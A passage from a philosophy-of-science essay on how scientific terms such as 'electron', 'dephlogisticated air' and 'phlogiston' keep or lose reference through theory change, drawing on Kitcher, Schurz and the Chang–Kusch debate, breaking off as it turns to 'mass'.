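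Arabatzis, in *Representing Electrons* (2006), writes the history of these changes as a kind of biography. He argues that the electron kept a stable identity through them because experiments gave the concept a component partly independent of any theory. In *Hidden entities and experimental practice* he points out that physicists measured the ratio of charge to mass in cathode rays, in radioactive rays, in the particles that leave hot metals, and in spectra. The results roughly agreed, which persuaded many physicists that electrons were real and let those with different theories recognise that they were studying the same thing. Thomson believed that cathode rays were subatomic particles, Walter Kaufmann in Germany that they were waves in the ether, and Paul Villard in France that they were charged particles of hydrogen, but all three accepted the same value for the ratio.

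If Kaufmann thought that the rays were waves, he can hardly have agreed that they had a mass and a charge in Thomson's sense. The three men probably shared something closer to a number that describes how far the rays bend in given fields. That is still enough for identification, as a fingerprint can identify a person about whom the police know nothing else. But physicists needed theory to connect the bending of rays in a tube with the widening of spectral lines, and Arabatzis accepts that theory is crucial in measuring anything hidden.

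Bain raises a more general objection in a review of *Representing Electrons*. Even if a core set of properties survives every change of theory, Bain writes, that is not a good reason to believe the core describes something real. Arabatzis acknowledges the difficulty and leaves it to realists, since a biography can have a fictional subject, such as Hamlet. The objection matters less for reference than it might seem, because if there are electrons, the shared measurements explain how Thomson and Bohr could both have talked about them, and if there are none, the question of which mapping is right does not arise.

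### A growing list of properties

In a 2001 paper, Bain and Norton made a stronger case for continuity. As Nola summarizes it, they argue that physicists kept most of what they had found out about the electron's properties and added to it. The early findings are its charge, its ratio of mass to charge, and Robert Millikan's finding that electric charge comes only in whole multiples of one unit. Later findings include spin and Wolfgang Pauli's 1925 exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state.

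They also look for a structure that runs through successive theories, which they define as the smallest part of the latest theory that can explain the success of the earlier ones. For the electron they propose the Hamiltonian, a formula for a system's energy in terms of momentum and position. In classical physics, the Hamiltonian of an electron with momentum $p$ is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{(p-eA)^2}{2m} + e\varphi,$$

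where $A$ and $\varphi$ describe the magnetic and electric fields. In relativity theory it becomes

$$\mathcal{H} = \sqrt{(p-eA)^2c^2 + m^2c^4} + e\varphi.$$

For an electron moving much more slowly than light, the relativistic formula gives almost the same energy of motion as the classical one, after subtracting the constant $mc^2$. Thomson's cathode rays travelled at about a tenth of the speed of light, where the first correction is about a quarter of 1 per cent. His measurements were far too rough to reveal it. Quantum theory keeps the classical formula but treats $p$ as an operation on a wave, and later versions add terms for spin and for the electron's effects on the field around it. Nola holds that electrons satisfy each of these formulas imperfectly, but satisfy the later ones better.

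The formulas apply equally well to the muon, which has the same charge and spin as the electron but about 207 times the mass, so they would not identify the electron by themselves. The values of $e$ and $m$ pick out the electron, so identifying it depends mostly on the list of properties. The shared formulas explain why measurements made under an old theory remain usable under a new one. Rivat's restriction of reference to the range in which a theory is accurate would give the same result.

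Around 1900, physicists were already using the properties at the head of Bain and Norton's list to decide whether a new kind of ray consisted of corpuscles. They did not use orbits or twists in the ether for this. A historian could therefore have written down the important part of the list before quantum theory existed, which counts against the suspicion that Bain and Norton chose it with hindsight. The suspicion arises because the list leaves out what physicists gave up, including definite orbits, vibration at the frequency of light and FitzGerald's purely electrical mass, and any word would seem to keep its referent if one listed only the beliefs that survived.

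### Identical particles

Quantum theory raises a further question about whether physicists had always been talking about one kind of particle. If there are two coins and two boxes, there are four ways to put the coins in the boxes, and swapping the coins between the boxes gives a different arrangement. Now suppose that there are two electrons with the same spin and two states, $a$ and $b$, that they can occupy. There is only one arrangement, with one electron in each state, and the wave that describes it is

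$$\psi(x_1,x_2) = \frac{a(x_1)\,b(x_2) - a(x_2)\,b(x_1)}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Swapping the electrons changes only the sign of $\psi$, which has no measurable effect. If $a$ and $b$ are the same state, $\psi$ is zero everywhere, so the two electrons cannot be in the same state. This is the exclusion principle. It is an unusual property to list for an electron because it applies only when there is more than one.

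The formula does not assign particular electrons to particular states, so one cannot pick out an electron in a helium atom, name it and find the same one again later. In a thin beam of cathode rays, the electrons are far enough apart to be treated as having separate paths, so when Thomson spoke of a corpuscle travelling down the tube, he was not making a mistake that mattered. But a causal theorist can introduce "electron" by pointing to a particular electron only where the electrons do not overlap.

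The same theory makes it more likely that all these electrons belong to one kind. Suppose there were two kinds with nearly the same mass and charge, too close for Thomson or anyone since to tell apart. The exclusion principle applies only between identical particles, so the lowest state in an atom, which holds two electrons with opposite spins, could hold four, two of each kind. The three electrons of a lithium atom could all occupy that state, and lithium would not be the reactive metal that it is. The periodic table is therefore evidence that the samples called "electrons" do not include a second, nearly identical kind. Measurements of $e/m$ alone could not have provided that evidence. For most words we have weaker evidence that the samples are all of one kind, and samples of chlorine turned out to contain atoms of two different weights.

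We can trace electrons as a kind from Thomson's tubes to the present, but we often cannot trace an individual electron from one moment to the next. Electrons therefore do not fit Kuhn's view that individuals, such as Mars, are easier to trace through a change of theory than kinds. In quantum field theory, the successor to the theory of the 1920s, electrons are excitations of a single field that extends through all space, and the field can be in a state with no definite number of electrons. The extension of "electron", unlike that of "whale", is then not quite a collection of separate things. If field theory is right, Thomson and present-day physicists have been naming the same kind, but he was wrong to think that its members were tiny bodies.

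## "Dephlogisticated air" and reference that varies between uses

Stoney seems to have used "electron" sometimes for an amount of charge and sometimes for the thing that carries it. The reference of "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for oxygen, may have varied even more. Philip Kitcher argues in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) that the name referred to oxygen in some of Priestley's sentences and to nothing in others.

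### What Priestley found

According to phlogiston theory, which goes back to the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl, anything that can burn contains phlogiston and releases it into the air when it burns. Wood that has lost its phlogiston is ash. A metal heated in air also loses phlogiston and turns into a powder called a calx, which chemists now call an oxide. A calx that takes phlogiston back becomes metal again. Animals breathe out phlogiston, and air can hold only so much of it, so a candle under a glass soon goes out and a mouse suffocates. Plants make the air fit to breathe again by removing phlogiston.

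In *Experiments and Observations on Different Kinds of Air* (1775), Priestley describes how he came across the new gas. On 1 August 1774 he put some red calx of mercury into a glass vessel full of liquid mercury and heated it with a lens twelve inches across. The calx gave off a gas in which a candle burned with a remarkably strong flame. He took it for a gas he already knew, now called nitrous oxide, in which a candle burns but animals die.

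Priestley first suspected that the new gas was fit to breathe in March 1775, when he tested it as he usually tested air, by mixing it with "nitrous air" (nitric oxide). Nitric oxide combines with oxygen to form red fumes that dissolve in water, so the mixture shrinks. On 8 March he shut a mouse in a jar of the gas. In common air the mouse would have lived for about a quarter of an hour, but it lasted half an hour and revived when he held it to the fire. After more tests with nitrous air, he judged the gas to be between four and five times as good as common air. Common air is about 21 per cent oxygen, so pure oxygen should be about 4.8 times as good. He later breathed some himself and thought that his chest felt "peculiarly light and easy" afterwards.

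Priestley proposed the name "dephlogisticated air" in a letter of 15 March 1775, which the Royal Society printed in *An Account of Further Discoveries in Air*. He thought that the more phlogiston air could take up from the lungs, the fitter it was to breathe. Since the new gas could take up so much, he reasoned that it must contain very little already, hence the name. He had in mind a scale that ran from dephlogisticated air, with the least phlogiston possible, through common air and phlogisticated air to nitrous air, with the most. He did not mean that he had removed phlogiston from ordinary air, since his vessel had contained only mercury and calx.

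If phlogiston does not exist, no gas is air that has lost its phlogiston. Reading the name as "air with less phlogiston than common air" doesn't help, because common air contains no phlogiston and no gas can contain less. Yet it seems plainly true that a mouse lives longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air. Henry Cavendish also reported that exploding "inflammable air" (hydrogen) with dephlogisticated air sometimes produced pure water and sometimes water with a little acid in it. Kitcher explains the acid by a small amount of nitrogen in the oxygen, and this explanation works only if Cavendish was talking about oxygen.

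### Kitcher's reference potential

Kitcher thinks the puzzle comes from looking for a single referent shared by every use of an expression. He compares the case to that of an invented millionairess, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impostor to lead her public life. The impostor makes friends with neighbours who have read about Eustacia in the newspapers. When George tells Alice that Eustacia has invited them to go skiing, he is talking about the impostor, but another neighbour who promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen is talking about the millionairess, and can't keep his promise. None of the neighbours thinks the name has two referents.

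Kitcher works out what a speaker referred to on a particular occasion by looking for the initiating event, which connects that use of the word to something in the world. In that event, somebody may have been in contact with a sample or singled a thing out by description. A word's reference potential is the set of events that a community is disposed to accept as initiating events for it.

Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, adds an account of the speaker's intentions. Scientists intend to refer to what others refer to, to natural kinds, and to what they can specify, and these intentions can conflict. A speaker who only wants to refer to what others refer to borrows the reference of some earlier use, so we have to trace the earlier uses back until we reach a sample or a description. The right account of any use is the one that best explains why the speaker said what he did, assuming that his beliefs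 and desires are related to the world much as ours are.

Two of Priestley's sentences show how the reference varies. In one, he reasons that the new gas can take more phlogiston from nitrous air than common air can, that it "therefore originally contains less of this principle", and that he must now find out how it came "to be so much dephlogisticated". If we translate "dephlogisticated" as "oxygen", his reasoning no longer follows, because a gas's capacity for phlogiston is no reason to call it oxygen. Kitcher therefore traces this use to Stahl's definition of phlogiston and concludes that the term here refers to nothing. In the other sentence, Priestley says that he had "ascertained the superior goodness of dephlogisticated air by mice living in it" and was curious to taste it. The gas the mice had breathed explains this remark and Stahl's definition does not, so here Priestley referred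 to oxygen.

Kitcher's verdict on the argument about nitrous air is open to doubt. Priestley picks out the gas there as "this new species of air" and uses "dephlogisticated" only to describe it, and people can describe a thing wrongly while still talking about it. A clearer case is his remark that he might have expected the purest air to be air with less phlogiston than the atmosphere, but "had no idea that such a composition was possible". He was recalling a time when he had a description of such air but no sample of it.

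Phlogiston chemists could understand one another because they all believed that the gas from red calx was the same as the gas one would get by removing the phlogiston from air. A listener who confused the two would only have made Priestley's own mistake. Kitcher calls a word theory-laden when its use depends on a belief of this kind, and he thinks scientists can't do without such words. If Priestley had cautiously invented a new name for the gas in his first jar, he would have needed another for the second, because using the same name for both assumes that the same procedure always produces the same gas.

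This is also Kitcher's answer to Kuhn and Feyerabend. Antoine Lavoisier, who developed the oxygen theory, may have had no single expression that matched every use of "dephlogisticated air". But he knew what Priestley believed about the gas, so he could work out what Priestley was referring to each time. The two men could therefore state their disagreement.

### Sorting the uses

The philosopher Christina McLeish objects that Kitcher has no principled way to tell the uses that refer from those that do not. She calls this the discrimination problem and argues that none of the possible solutions works.

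Modern readers can easily sort Priestley's uses of the term because they know about oxygen. But if the sorting depends on their knowledge, then whether Priestley succeeded in referring depends on what they think, and Kitcher had promised to explain Priestley's words by Priestley's own beliefs. Appealing to his intentions doesn't help much, because he believed the gas in the jar was the gas in the description and so had no reason to intend one rather than the other.

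Another possibility is to rely on facts that don't depend on anyone's beliefs, like the presence of oxygen in Priestley's jar. McLeish replies that this runs into the qua problem, because the sample was also, for example, a gas and a thing that makes candles burn brightly. This is perhaps the easiest of her objections to answer, because Priestley had compared the sample with other gases. A candle burned in nitrous oxide, but he thought animals could not live in it, and both candles and mice did less well in common air than in the sample. Of the gases he knew, only oxygen passed all his tests. So we can tell what Priestley named when he was talking about the sample, but not which of his uses of the term were about it.

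One might also ask what Priestley would have said if somebody had explained modern chemistry to him. McLeish doubts that there is any fact about this, and sees no reason why such a fact would determine what Priestley referred to in the 1770s. Priestley did learn of Lavoisier's theory, and he kept rejecting it until he died in 1804.

In some of Priestley's sentences, it is hard to tell what "dephlogisticated air" refers to. Priestley once wanted to show some friends how to make it, but the only apparatus at hand was a gun barrel that he had filled with charcoal the day before. He warned them that some charcoal would remain, so he could not count on the air being dephlogisticated. The first pint was indeed strongly nitrous, though the last was more than twice as good as common air. His warning was true if he meant oxygen, because hot charcoal uses up oxygen. It was also a sensible inference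 from his theory if he meant air without phlogiston, since the theory held that charcoal is full of phlogiston. Either reading explains why he said it. Kitcher accepts that such ties can occur, but points out that we can still list the candidates and compare each with our own theory.

McLeish thinks such ties are typical of the cases worth arguing about, and that deciding them either way is arbitrary. She extends Field's account of words that stand for two things at once, and proposes that terms like "dephlogisticated air" partly referred and partly failed to refer. Her proposal removes the need to sort the uses, but it may have an unacceptable consequence. Field counts a sentence containing such a word as true only if it is true whichever way one takes the word. By that standard Priestley's report about the mouse isn't true, even though an experiment with a mouse and oxygen could confirm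 it.

It is hard to deny that Priestley was talking about oxygen when he described breathing "dephlogisticated air", even if McLeish is right that no principle separates the uses that refer from those that don't. We can recognise a clear case of reference without a rule that covers every case, just as we can tell children from adults without knowing exactly when childhood ends. But this does not settle what, if anything, the term refers to in the gun barrel case.

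### Several names for one gas

Chemists of the time do not seem to have worried about telling these uses apart. Seifert, Blumenthal and Ladyman, in *Reference, Natural Kinds, and Elements* (2018), studied how late eighteenth-century chemists referred to colourless gases. In most of their examples, a chemist first identified a gas by describing how to make it and at least one distinctive observable property. Names and theories about the gas's composition came later. Several chemists often named the same gas, and a chemist who held one theory sometimes used the rival theory's name interchangeably with his own. "Dephlogisticated air" was almost exactly equivalent to the other names for oxygen, although "dephlogisticated" by itself had no equivalent in Lavoisier's chemistry.

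Priestley fits this pattern. For seven months he had no special name for the gas and identified it by the calx it came from. About two weeks after proposing "dephlogisticated air", he wrote to a friend about "the pure air I discovered in London", the same gas under a name that didn't mention phlogiston.

Interchangeable names do not prove that the names refer to anything. Boantza and Gal quote James St John, a supporter of the oxygen theory, who wrote in 1788 that the matter of heat was the same thing "whether we call it phlogiston, caloric, or in plain English, fire". Chemists now think that there is no such matter. The names for oxygen are better evidence of reference because they came with instructions for making the gas, and anyone who followed them got a jar of it to test.

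### Mapping words, phrases or single uses

A mapping that translated Priestley's vocabulary word by word would pair "air" with "gas" and "dephlogisticated" with nothing, so it would wrongly treat "dephlogisticated air" as referring to nothing. Pairing the whole phrase with "oxygen" keeps Priestley's reports about mice and candles true, so here the mapping has to translate the phrase as a unit.

Kitcher's account suggests mapping each use of a word separately. Suppose that Priestley's writings contain the name 64 times, and that 12 of these uses depend on the description for their reference. At the rates used earlier for "atom", mapping all 64 to "oxygen" takes 30 bits, 10 for the word and 20 for the false belief that the gas is short of phlogiston. Mapping the 12 uses to nothing and the other 52 to "oxygen" takes 82 bits, 6 to pick out each of the 12 and 10 for "oxygen". The extra bits don't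 make any more of Priestley's sentences true, since a sentence about nothing isn't true. A rule that sorted the uses by context might be much shorter than a list, but according to McLeish there is no such rule.

The simplest mapping therefore pairs "dephlogisticated air" with oxygen throughout, in agreement with the chemists who replaced one name with the other. But it is a poor guide to Priestley's reasoning. It turns "this gas can absorb a great deal of phlogiston, so it is dephlogisticated" into a bad argument for calling the gas oxygen, and this loss doesn't affect a score that counts only false sentences.

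Mapping each use separately is more valuable when a word covers two real things. Cavendish and Priestley made inflammable air both by pouring acid on metals and by passing steam over hot iron, and they correctly assumed that both procedures gave the same gas. Kitcher imagines a world in which the second procedure uses a liquid that merely resembles water and yields a different gas, "pseudohydrogen". Suppose that Cavendish had reported 64 measurements in that world, half of them on each gas. Mapping "inflammable air" to "hydrogen" throughout would take 522 bits, including 16 bits to correct each of the 32 wrong values. Using both words, with one bit per report to mark which applies, would take 84 bits.

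Something similar happened with nitrogen. *Air and Water*, a chapter on Cavendish's chemistry, notes that chemists of the period called nitrogen "phlogisticated air", as the counterpart of dephlogisticated air. In the 1890s Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen from the atmosphere was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemical compounds, because it contained about 1 per cent of argon, a then-unidentified gas. If we map "phlogisticated air" to pure nitrogen in every use, every density that the older chemists measured accurately on atmospheric samples counts as an error, but those measurements count as correct if we map each use according to where the sample came from.

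## What in modern chemistry corresponds to phlogiston

Priestley collected dephlogisticated air in jars, but nobody ever collected phlogiston, though for some years several chemists thought they had. David Lewis and Putnam concluded that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. The other candidates for its referent are oxygen, hydrogen, the matter of fire, chemical energy and electrons.

### The candidates

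Nobody seems to have seriously proposed that phlogiston corresponds to oxygen, though critics of the causal theory of reference raise the idea as an objection. Chemists thought phlogiston left a burning body, whereas oxygen combines with it.

Some chemists identified phlogiston with hydrogen. Cavendish isolated hydrogen in 1766, called it inflammable air and equated it with phlogiston (Kusch 2015, *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*). In 1783 Priestley used a burning lens to heat calx of lead in a vessel of inflammable air that stood over water. The calx turned into lead and the gas disappeared, as one would expect if calx and phlogiston make metal. According to Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Lavoisier reinterpreted this result. He argued that the calx must have lost weight in becoming metal, so it had given off oxygen, which had combined with the gas to form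 water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, where any water would be visible, and found some. In 1784 he stopped identifying inflammable air with phlogiston.

Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, argues that "phlogiston" always referred to the matter of fire, and that Lavoisier dropped the word but kept its referent under the name "caloric". This reading fits the chemists who thought fire was a substance, but Stahl thought heat was a motion of particles. Lavoisier also held that the caloric released in burning came from the oxygen gas, not the fuel, so he would have had to change where phlogiston was located as well as its name. Since there is no matter of fire, "phlogiston" would have no referent even if Lewowicz is right about what it meant.

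The chemist Alexander Crum Brown wrote in 1864 that earlier chemists had undoubtedly meant potential energy by "phlogiston". A recent version of this idea identifies phlogiston with the Gibbs chemical potential of a material with respect to its oxide, roughly the energy the material can make available by turning into the oxide. Habashi (2006), in *Polemic history phlogiston theory electron chem equation gibbs energy*, finds this too complicated and compares phlogiston with the electron instead. *Lost in Innovation* credits Gilbert Lewis with a similar comparison in 1926, and adds that free electrons give metals their common properties, which phlogiston chemists had tried to explain and Lavoisier had not. Chang found that John Elliott proposed in 1780 that chemists rename phlogiston "electron", more than a century before Stoney introduced the word.

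The table compares the candidates with what phlogiston should do in each reaction.

| Candidate | Burning or calcining: phlogiston should leave the body | Metal in acid: it should leave the metal | Calx heated with charcoal: it should pass from charcoal to calx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | enters the body | plays no part if the acid is hydrochloric | leaves the calx |
| Hydrogen | absent from metals and pure charcoal | comes off, but from the acid | absent from pure charcoal |
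| Heat | comes off | comes off | usually goes in, from the fire |
| Chemical energy | decreases | decreases | charcoal loses it and the metal regains it |
| Electrons | shift from the body to oxygen | pass from the metal to the acid's hydrogen | pass from carbon to the metal |

Energy and electrons do best, but they give different amounts. Woodcock, in *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage*, answers Habashi with the formula

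$$\text{phlogiston} = nFE,$$

where $n$ is the number of electrons transferred, $F$ is the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs) and $E$ is the voltage of the reaction. Zinc and iron each give up two electrons per atom in dilute acid. The standard voltage is 0.76 for zinc and 0.44 for iron, so zinc releases about 147 kilojoules per mole and iron about 85. If phlogiston is energy, zinc contains more of it than iron does. If it is the electrons that the metal gives up, the two contain the same amount.

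Electrons also differ from phlogiston in where they go when a metal calcines. Phlogiston was supposed to escape into the air, but the metal's electrons stay in the calx, attached to the oxygen that has combined with the metal.

### Schurz's correspondence theorem

The best case for a modern counterpart comes from a theorem about any successful theory and its successor. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, sets out four conditions:

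1. The two theories share a vocabulary for describing observations, and they share a range of circumstances, $A$, which divides into at least two kinds, $A_1$, $A_2$ and so on.
2. The old theory contains an expression, $\varphi$, that one can test for in every kind of circumstance. For each kind, the theory implies a measurement sentence, $A_i \rightarrow (\varphi \leftrightarrow R_i)$. In words, a thing in circumstances $A_i$ shows the reaction $R_i$ if and only if $\varphi$ is true of it.
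3. The new theory implies the same predictions from one kind of circumstance to another, and needs its own theoretical terms to do so.
4. Neither theory's account of what a thing is like inside implies anything about which circumstances people will put it in.

If all four hold, the new theory must contain an expression $\varphi^*$ such that

$$A \rightarrow (\varphi \leftrightarrow \varphi^*).$$

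Anywhere in the shared range, then, the old expression is true of a thing exactly when the new one is.

Suppose that $A_1$ is being heated in air and $R_1$ is turning into a calx, while $A_2$ is being placed in acid and $R_2$ is dissolving to form a salt. The measurement sentences let a chemist who has seen a metal calcine predict that it will dissolve, even if nobody has ever put it in acid. Watching metals in a furnace could not by itself support a prediction about acid, so the new theory must also contain something that links the two. Schurz proves that its links amount to a single expression, $\varphi^*$, with measurement sentences of the same form. In each kind of circumstance, $\varphi$ and $\varphi^*$ are each true exactly when $R_i$ happens, so they are true of the same things.

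The new theory may contain several expressions that would serve as $\varphi^*$, but it must imply that they are all equivalent within $A$, though they need not be equivalent outside it.

The second condition matters most. If a theory has a separate cause for each thing it explains, each cause has only one measurement sentence, and the proof fails. Schurz's example is Aristotle's physics, which had a different cause for each kind of motion, so its causes have no counterparts in Newton's physics.

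### Phlogiston-richness and dephlogistication

Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, set the two theories side by side. Slightly simplified, their comparison looks like this:

| Reaction | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Calcination | metal (calx + phlogiston) → calx + phlogisticated air | metal + oxygen → oxide |
| Salt formation | metal (calx + phlogiston) + acid → salt + inflammable air | metal + acid → salt + hydrogen |
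| Reduction with charcoal | calx + charcoal (ash + phlogiston) → metal + ash | oxide + carbon → metal + carbon dioxide |
| Reduction with inflammable air | calx + phlogiston → metal | oxide + hydrogen → metal + water |

Phlogiston chemists thought a metal was a compound and its calx was simpler, while modern chemists think the reverse. But both groups expected the same solids to appear under the same conditions.

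Schurz pairs "rich in phlogiston" with "electropositive", which describes substances whose atoms readily give up electrons. Schurz and Votsis add that the atoms must not have given them up already, as the zinc in calx of zinc has. "Dephlogistication" corresponds to donating electrons to a partner that attracts them more strongly. In calcination the partner is oxygen, and when charcoal burns, the carbon's electrons likewise shift towards oxygen. "Phlogistication" corresponds to accepting electrons. The two processes remain opposites, as they were for Stahl, so when charcoal turns a calx back into metal, the charcoal loses electrons and the metal gains them.

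Salt formation shows why Cavendish's mistake was natural. When zinc dissolves in acid, it gives electrons to hydrogen ions, which leave as hydrogen gas. The gas gets all its nuclei from the acid and all its electrons from the metal, so part of the inflammable air did come from the metal, though only about a two-thousandth by weight.

The exact "if and only if" holds over a narrower range than the table suggests. Copper turns into a calx when heated in air but does not dissolve in dilute sulphuric acid. Modern chemistry therefore does not imply that whatever calcines will dissolve, and the third condition fails unless we leave copper out of $A$ or use nitric acid, which dissolves it. Eighteenth-century chemists could find such exceptions by trial, so we do not need the new theory to identify them.

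The theorem gives no counterpart for "phlogiston" itself, because that word has no measurement sentences of its own. Chemists could test whether a substance was rich in phlogiston or had lost it, but they had no reaction for determining what phlogiston was like apart from the things that contained it. Identifying it with inflammable air would have given them a test for phlogiston itself, but Schurz and Votsis note that this identification fails for some of the reactions.

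In the old theory, there is a substance $X$ whose release, $f(X)$, has certain effects. We can write this as $\exists X\, S(f(X))$. According to Schurz, the new theory keeps only $\exists X\, S(X)$, which means that some process $X$ has those effects. That process need not be the release of anything. So if dephlogistication is the donation of electrons, it does not follow that phlogiston is electrons.

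### Preserving predictions and preserving meaning

The mapping carries over many predictions with only three short pairings. If we instead paired all the phlogiston words with nothing, we would have to rewrite each prediction separately. But the mapping's simplicity does not yet show that Stahl or Priestley was talking about electrons.

Ladyman defends ontic structural realism, the view that science tells us about the structure of relations in the world rather than about objects that exist independently of that structure. On his reading of the episode, phlogiston chemists could be right that combustion, calcination and respiration are processes of one kind, and that other processes reverse them, whatever their words referred to. A mapping that preserves this pattern is good evidence that the chemists had found it, but much weaker evidence about what their words referred to, because different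 things can fit the same pattern.

Cavendish gave an example in 1784, long before anyone knew of electrons. He had come to think that inflammable air was water with extra phlogiston and that dephlogisticated air was water without its phlogiston. Adding dephlogisticated air to a body, he wrote, "comes to the same thing" as removing its phlogiston and adding water. If $w$ stands for water and $p$ for phlogiston, exploding the two gases together gives

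$$(w + p) + (w - p) = 2w,$$

which is the water that he found. He thought it would be very difficult to decide by experiment between his theory and Lavoisier's.

His scheme even resembles what happens when an electric current decomposes water. At one terminal, water takes up electrons and gives off hydrogen, and at the other it loses electrons and gives off oxygen. Chang points out that Johann Ritter, a German chemist of the next generation, had a similar theory, in which negative electricity combined with water to make hydrogen. Yet both men thought water was an element, so they were badly wrong about what the substances were, even though the structure of their theories closely matched the modern account.

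Schurz accepts that the correspondence does not preserve the whole meaning of the old expressions and is not true by definition, but he argues that they refer indirectly. If we assign "dephlogistication" the same referent as "donation of electrons", every measurement sentence stays true. He distinguishes the outer structure of dephlogistication (how it is causally related to what chemists observe) from its inner structure (what it consists of). The old theory got only the outer structure right. Schurz thinks that present science is often in a similar position. He is confident that protons exist, because they explain so many measurements, but less sure about the quarks inside them, which nobody can isolate.

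The word "assign" is a weak point, because the reference we can assign to an old word may differ from what its users referred to. But the distinction between inner and outer structure fits the way people talk about processes. Someone who believes that a bank transfer moves coins from one vault to another can still refer to last Friday's transfer, though "the coins that moved on Friday" refers to nothing. Phlogiston chemists had many samples of dephlogistication, including metals dissolving in hydrochloric acid, which contains no oxygen. The samples therefore can't all have been cases of oxygen uptake, but they do fit the donation of electrons. It is reasonable to say that the chemists referred to this process and misdescribed it, and that "phlogiston" referred to nothing.

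As with "dephlogisticated air", the simplest mapping gives this answer if it translates the expression as a whole. Otherwise it will probably pair "phlogiston" with "electron", because that is the shortest rule that covers the reactions. The evidence about how chemists abandoned phlogiston suggests this pairing would be wrong.

### How believers gave it up

The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan defended phlogiston in a book of 1787. He held that phlogiston was inflammable air, which all metals contained and which formed fixed air (carbon dioxide) when it combined with dephlogisticated air. To reconcile this with Cavendish's experiment, he said that the same two gases made water at high temperatures and fixed air at low ones. Within a year, Marie-Anne Lavoisier had translated the book into French, and her husband and his allies had replied to it chapter by chapter.

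Kirwan conceded in 1791, mainly because, in words Kusch quotes, he knew of "no clear and decisive experiment" showing that phlogiston and dephlogisticated air form fixed air. According to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, he had also been unable to make fixed air himself.

Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791, although the existence of inflammable air was not in doubt. If "phlogiston" had simply been his name for that gas, he could have said that phlogiston existed but was not in metals. He presumably thought that nothing deserved the name unless metals and other combustible bodies contained it. This is evidence against identifying phlogiston with hydrogen, and it comes from the chemist who had most reason to accept that identification. It is not conclusive, because converts also had a new French name for the gas and may have had no further use for the old one.

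In Germany the dispute depended on one experiment. Kusch, following the historian Karl Hufbauer, reports that several phlogiston chemists claimed in 1790 and 1791 that freshly made calx of mercury gives off no oxygen when heated. They later granted that oxygen came off, but said it came from water the calx had absorbed. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt heated fresh calx in Berlin before more than a dozen witnesses, using some his opponents had sent him. The weight of the oxygen equaled the weight the calx had lost. Resistance faded over the next few months.

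These chemists treated the claim that a calx contains no oxygen as essential to phlogiston theory. Someone who meant electrons by "phlogiston", or anything that behaved like them, could have accepted that a calx contains oxygen and kept phlogiston. Priestley did roughly that. According to Kusch, he accepted from 1796 that metals combine with oxygen but went on believing in phlogiston. In *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston*, published that year, he told the French chemists who had answered Kirwan that if they gained as much by answering him, "your power will be universally established".

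### Whether chemists abandoned phlogiston too soon

Chang argues that no argument available in the 1780s was strong enough to justify dropping phlogiston, and that fewer chemists dropped it immediately than historians have supposed. Lavoisier's theory had serious failures. It implied that all acids contain oxygen, which hydrochloric acid does not. It also implied that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas as it condenses, but gunpowder burns without any gas around it, because its oxygen is already in the solid. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, wrote that the French system "already totters on its base".

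In a later book, which Kusch discusses, Chang concludes that chemists should have kept both theories going. Phlogiston had links with what we now call energy and electricity, and research on it might have led to the electron sooner.

Kusch replies that most chemists had good reasons to switch to Lavoisier's chemistry, including reasons to trust his measurements. In France, 45 authors had accepted the main points of the new chemistry by 1789 and 24 more did so in the 1790s, while only 6 kept resisting. Three of the people Chang lists as holdouts against Lavoisier or as undecided had died by 1786. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the connection between phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better.

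Kusch's most important objection about reference is that there was no single phlogiston theory to preserve. Chang usually describes phlogiston as a fluid too light to weigh, which makes it look like a precursor of the electron. But Kirwan's phlogiston was a weighable gas, and so was Cavendish's in 1766. A modern counterpart that suits one of these chemists may not suit another, and Cavendish changed his mind between 1766 and 1784. The chemists did agree fairly well about which reactions added phlogiston and which removed it, and the theorem gives counterparts for just the expressions that describe adding and removing it.

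Chang does not think that Lavoisier's campaigning alone explains why phlogiston never came back. Chemists were also increasingly thinking of substances as combinations of building blocks that keep their weight, whereas phlogiston belonged to an older way of thinking, in which a "principle" gives other substances a property, such as being able to burn. Electrons do not fit that older description well, since they are present both in substances that burn and in those that do not.

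### A network model of the period's vocabulary

In *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks*, Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026) looked for the change in Royal Society publications from the 1750s to the 1800s. They selected 2,337 texts that contained terms relevant to the discovery of oxygen. They used a statistical model to sort the vocabulary into six topics, each a list of words that tend to occur together, and to describe each text as a mixture of these topics. For each decade, they linked texts with similar mixtures to form a network.

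Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb also analysed each decade separately. A topic that centred on "air" in the 1780s, with "acid" among its ten leading words, centred on "acid" by the 1800s. "Oxygen" had appeared further down the list, and "calx" and "phlogiston" had dropped out of the top fifty. The number of links in the network roughly doubled, from 30,037 to 62,639, though the first and last decades had about the same number of texts. The network's modularity, which measures how clearly it divides into groups, fell from 0.39 to 0.19, and the number of groups fell from five to three. The researchers take this to mean that ideas had become more mixed and that communication may have required more effort.

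The texts are all in English, so Lavoisier's French papers are missing. The method records which words occur together, not what they refer to. Chemists replaced "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" as a name for the same gas, but they dropped "phlogiston" because they stopped believing the substance existed. In a list of the fifty leading words, both changes would show up as an old word dropping out.

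## "Mass" and reference divided between two quantities

The difficulty with Newton's "mass" is that relativity theory contains two quantities that fit the word, whereas nothing in modern chemistry fits "phlogiston" well enough to be its referent. The two quantities are almost equal for anything that moves much more slowly than light, which includes every body that Newton and his followers weighed or tracked.

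A body's rest mass, $m$, is the mass that someone moving along with the body would measure. Its relativistic mass is $\gamma m$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

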